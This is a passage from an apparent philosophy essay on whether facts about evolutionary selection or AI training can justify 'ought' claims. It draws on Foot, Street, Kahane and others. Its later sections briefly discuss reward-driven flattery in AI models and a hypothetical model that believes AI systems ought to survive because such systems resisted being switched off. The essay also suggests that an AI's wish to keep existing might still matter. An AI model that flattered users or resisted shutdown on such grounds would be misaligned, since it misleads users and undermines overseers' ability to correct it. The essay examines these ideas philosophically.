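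Foot's account does not support the view that the winners of selection are good. She judged a trait by the part it plays in the life of a kind of creature, and treated whether selection had favoured it as a separate question. A wolf that lets others do the hunting might leave more offspring than its companions and still be defective by her standard.

Foot's theory has a difficulty of its own. Male lions often kill cubs that they did not father. Sharon Street, who argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that selection shaped our values, imagines that humans had evolved along similar lines and felt that such killings were called for. Foot would not have had to approve of the killings, since she thought humans could ask whether they had good reason to act as they did. But then those reasons, not the habits of the species, would determine whether the killings were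 justified.

AI systems don't have a settled way of life that would show what they need. The same model may write code in one conversation and console a widower in another. We could judge it by what its makers intended, as we judge a watch or a bomb. But by that standard, a bomb that fails to explode is a bad bomb, even though its failure is good for the people near it.

Functions seem to offer a more direct link from selection to "ought". A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. According to a theory that the philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan developed, this history makes pumping the heart's function. A cardiologist can then say that a fluttering heart is not doing what it ought to do. If the theory is correct, this "ought" rests on facts about selection.

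Saying that a heart ought to pump blood only compares the heart with a standard. The proteins of the rabies virus also have functions. If a mutation stopped them from getting the virus into nerve cells, they would be failing to do what they "ought" to do, but nobody would have any reason to repair them.

The same applies to AI. OpenAI thought that users' ratings had helped to make GPT-4o more flattering. If this counts as selection of the relevant kind, then whatever produced the flattery inside the model had flattery as its function. A model that told a user her business plan was hopeless would be malfunctioning, but OpenAI would still have good reason to prefer it.

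What someone ought to do, all things considered, depends on all the reasons for and against doing it. Each narrower "ought" leaves out some of them:

| Claim | Standard behind it | A reason it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Winchilsea ought to fight or apologise | The code of honour | Somebody might die over an insult |
| The wolf ought to join the hunt | How wolves live | The prey may be a farmer's sheep |
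| The heart ought to pump | What selection favoured in hearts | A dying patient may have refused resuscitation |
| The model ought to flatter | What users' ratings rewarded | Flattery can harm the user |

### Means and limits

Facts about selection can still guide people who already know what they want. A farmer who wants hens that live peacefully together should select whole cages of hens for breeding, as Muir did. A company that wants accurate agents should penalize wrong answers. These conclusions depend on the goal, and the same reasoning applies to bad goals, so a poisoner whose victim recovers ought, given his aim, to have used more poison.

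Facts about selection can also show that something is impossible. Most people accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If regulators cannot find every copy of an open-weight model, they have no duty to delete them all, though they may have a duty to delete the ones they can find.

Moving from "they cannot" to "they are not obliged" looks like a step from a fact to a moral conclusion. This was a particular problem for Hare's system. Pigden explains in *Ought-Implies-Can* that Hare treated "ought" statements as close to commands and held that commands never imply facts unless other facts are among the premises, yet he also held that "ought" implies "can".

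Pigden's earlier paper suggests in reply that "ought implies can" is a moral principle that people can reject, not a rule of logic. Martin Luther believed that God necessarily foreknows everything, which implies that people cannot act otherwise than they do. He also believed that God forbids some of what they do. Luther may have been wrong, but he was not contradicting himself. The principle is a very plausible value premise, but it can only release people from duties, not give them a duty to welcome what they cannot stop.

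Claims that something is impossible also deserve scrutiny. Ruse quotes the philosopher Richard Rorty, who imagined neurobiologists announcing that human brains could not adopt a proposed moral code. Rorty thought the natural response would be to try the code and see. People could respond the same way to the claim that competition makes restraint impossible for AI companies. Some companies' models already cheat far less than their rivals', so at least some restraint seems compatible with competition.

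### If the outcome is inevitable

Sutton's remark that people should embrace AI if it is the inevitable next step has an ancient precedent in the Idle Argument, which Cicero reports. The argument is that if you are fated to recover from an illness, or to die of it, that will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you might be fated to recover by calling the doctor.

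"Inevitable" can mean that something will happen whatever people do, or only that people will not in fact prevent it. A smoker may confidently predict that he will never quit, but he cannot use the prediction as a reason not to try, because his own decisions would make it true. Forecasts that companies and governments will keep racing to build AI likewise depend on what those companies and governments decide.

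But even if AI will eventually displace people whatever anyone does, resistance might still change when and how it happens. Doctors treat patients even though everyone eventually dies. If people could postpone their displacement from 2040 to 2440, about sixteen more generations could live their lives first. People might also be able to influence whether the AI systems that replaced them were cruel or kind.

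A better argument from inevitability is that hopeless resistance uses up effort that could do some good elsewhere. If nobody can stop a flood, people should move to higher ground instead of stacking sandbags. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the value of saving lives, and people can follow it without approving of the flood.

### Whether its origin can discredit a value

Facts about selection might instead undermine beliefs about values. Someone could argue that people want humanity to survive only because evolution made them favour their own kind, and that they should therefore give up that preference.

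Dismissing a belief because of where it came from is often a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of a suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease. Even if that were so, a critic would still have to examine the reasons Marx gave. But origins sometimes do matter. If you learn that you hold a belief only because somebody tossed a coin, you should stop relying on it. Kahane sets out the general form:

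1. The person's belief is explained by a certain process.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

To discredit a belief, the process that produced it has to explain it so fully that there is no room for good reasons. Even then, the explanation shows only that the belief is unjustified, and the belief could still be true. Nor does selection discredit everything it has shaped. Vavova notes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that evolution shaped our eyes and ears as well as our values. We can usually trust our eyes because an animal that sees a cliff where there is one is less likely to fall off it.

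Street asks whether anything similar could be true of values. She argues against realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. Human values fit what selection would favour. Across cultures, people tend to think they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. If selection had no connection with independent moral truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for selection to have led us to them. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

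A realist might answer that selection connects our values to moral truths, because ancestors who grasped those truths survived better. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. People who valued their children looked after them and so left more descendants, whether or not there was any moral truth to grasp. She also argues that careful reflection cannot correct for selection's influence, because we can only test our values against other values with the same history.

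Street concludes that realism is false, but not that nothing matters. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) replies that realists can accept one side of her dilemma if a certain claim about value is true and the other side if that claim is false, so evolution adds nothing to the doubts they already faced.

Kahane's warning against using such arguments selectively is more useful here. The philosophers Joshua Greene and Peter Singer have used evolution to discredit some common moral intuitions and so support utilitarianism. Greene suggests, for example, that we feel little for distant children because our ancestors never met people far away. Kahane points out that evolution also explains why we care about the children near us, so we could just as well conclude that we need not care about any children.

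A love of growth, exploration or talented offspring probably has evolutionary roots, just as loyalty to humanity does. Anyone who dismisses the wish for humanity to survive as an evolved bias therefore has the same reason to doubt the wish to fill the galaxy with intelligence.

Values that an AI system acquires in training need the same examination. Suppose a model tells every user that their idea is brilliant because users rewarded it for saying so. The rewards had little to do with how good the ideas were, so the praise is worthless as evidence of their quality. Suppose instead that a model came to believe lying is wrong because raters who had thought hard about honesty rewarded truthful answers. This is more like a child learning from her parents. The model's belief is about as well founded as the raters' belief, and if Street's argument undermines theirs, it undermines the model's too.

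A model might also come to believe that AI systems like itself ought to survive, because systems that believed this were harder to switch off. The belief would then have spread whether or not it was true, so the model's belief would be no evidence that people should keep the model running. People's belief that humanity ought to survive has the same weakness. Both beliefs would need other support, such as what AI systems or people would lose by dying.

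Debunking arguments discredit beliefs by explaining their origins, but they don't apply to wants. Selection gave people hunger, and that origin doesn't discredit a starving man's hunger. If an AI system really wanted to go on existing, tracing that want to selection or training would not show that the want didn't matter.

These arguments also assume that there is an independent truth about values, which a process could fail to find. If there is no such truth, as Street believes, the fact that selection produced a basic value cannot make that value mistaken. People and AI systems that disagreed about who should survive might then both be right about the facts and differ only in what they want.

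### Rejecting a forecast because it is unwelcome

In 1978 the microbiologist Bernard Davis gave the name "moralistic fallacy" to inferring what is the case from what ought to be, the reverse of the step from "is" to "ought". In an old example that Kahane describes, some people reasoned that evolution must be false because, if it were true, morality would be an illusion and everything would be permitted, which would be dreadful. Kahane finds several faults in this reasoning, including that it is irrational to reject an argument's premises merely because its conclusion is disturbing.

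People on both sides of the dispute about AI may be tempted to believe what they want to be true. A reader who dreads humanity losing control may decide that Hendrycks's forecast has to be wrong. An accelerationist who hopes to fill the universe with conscious minds may be too quick to assume that the winners of the competition will be conscious. Hendrycks's forecast does have weaknesses, such as its inference from selfish behaviour to selfish motives, but they would be weaknesses even if the forecast were good news.

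A disturbing conclusion can justify checking an argument more carefully. Kahane recommends this for the argument that no values are justified, because anyone who accepted it by mistake might stop responding to things that really matter. An AI forecast that is wrong in either direction could do serious harm, so people have reason to look for errors in comforting forecasts as well as frightening ones.

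It is also not a fallacy to predict that people will prevent a disaster because they can see how bad it would be. That is a claim about how people behave, and it is sometimes correct. But it needs evidence that they will notice the danger in time, know how to stop it and agree to do so.
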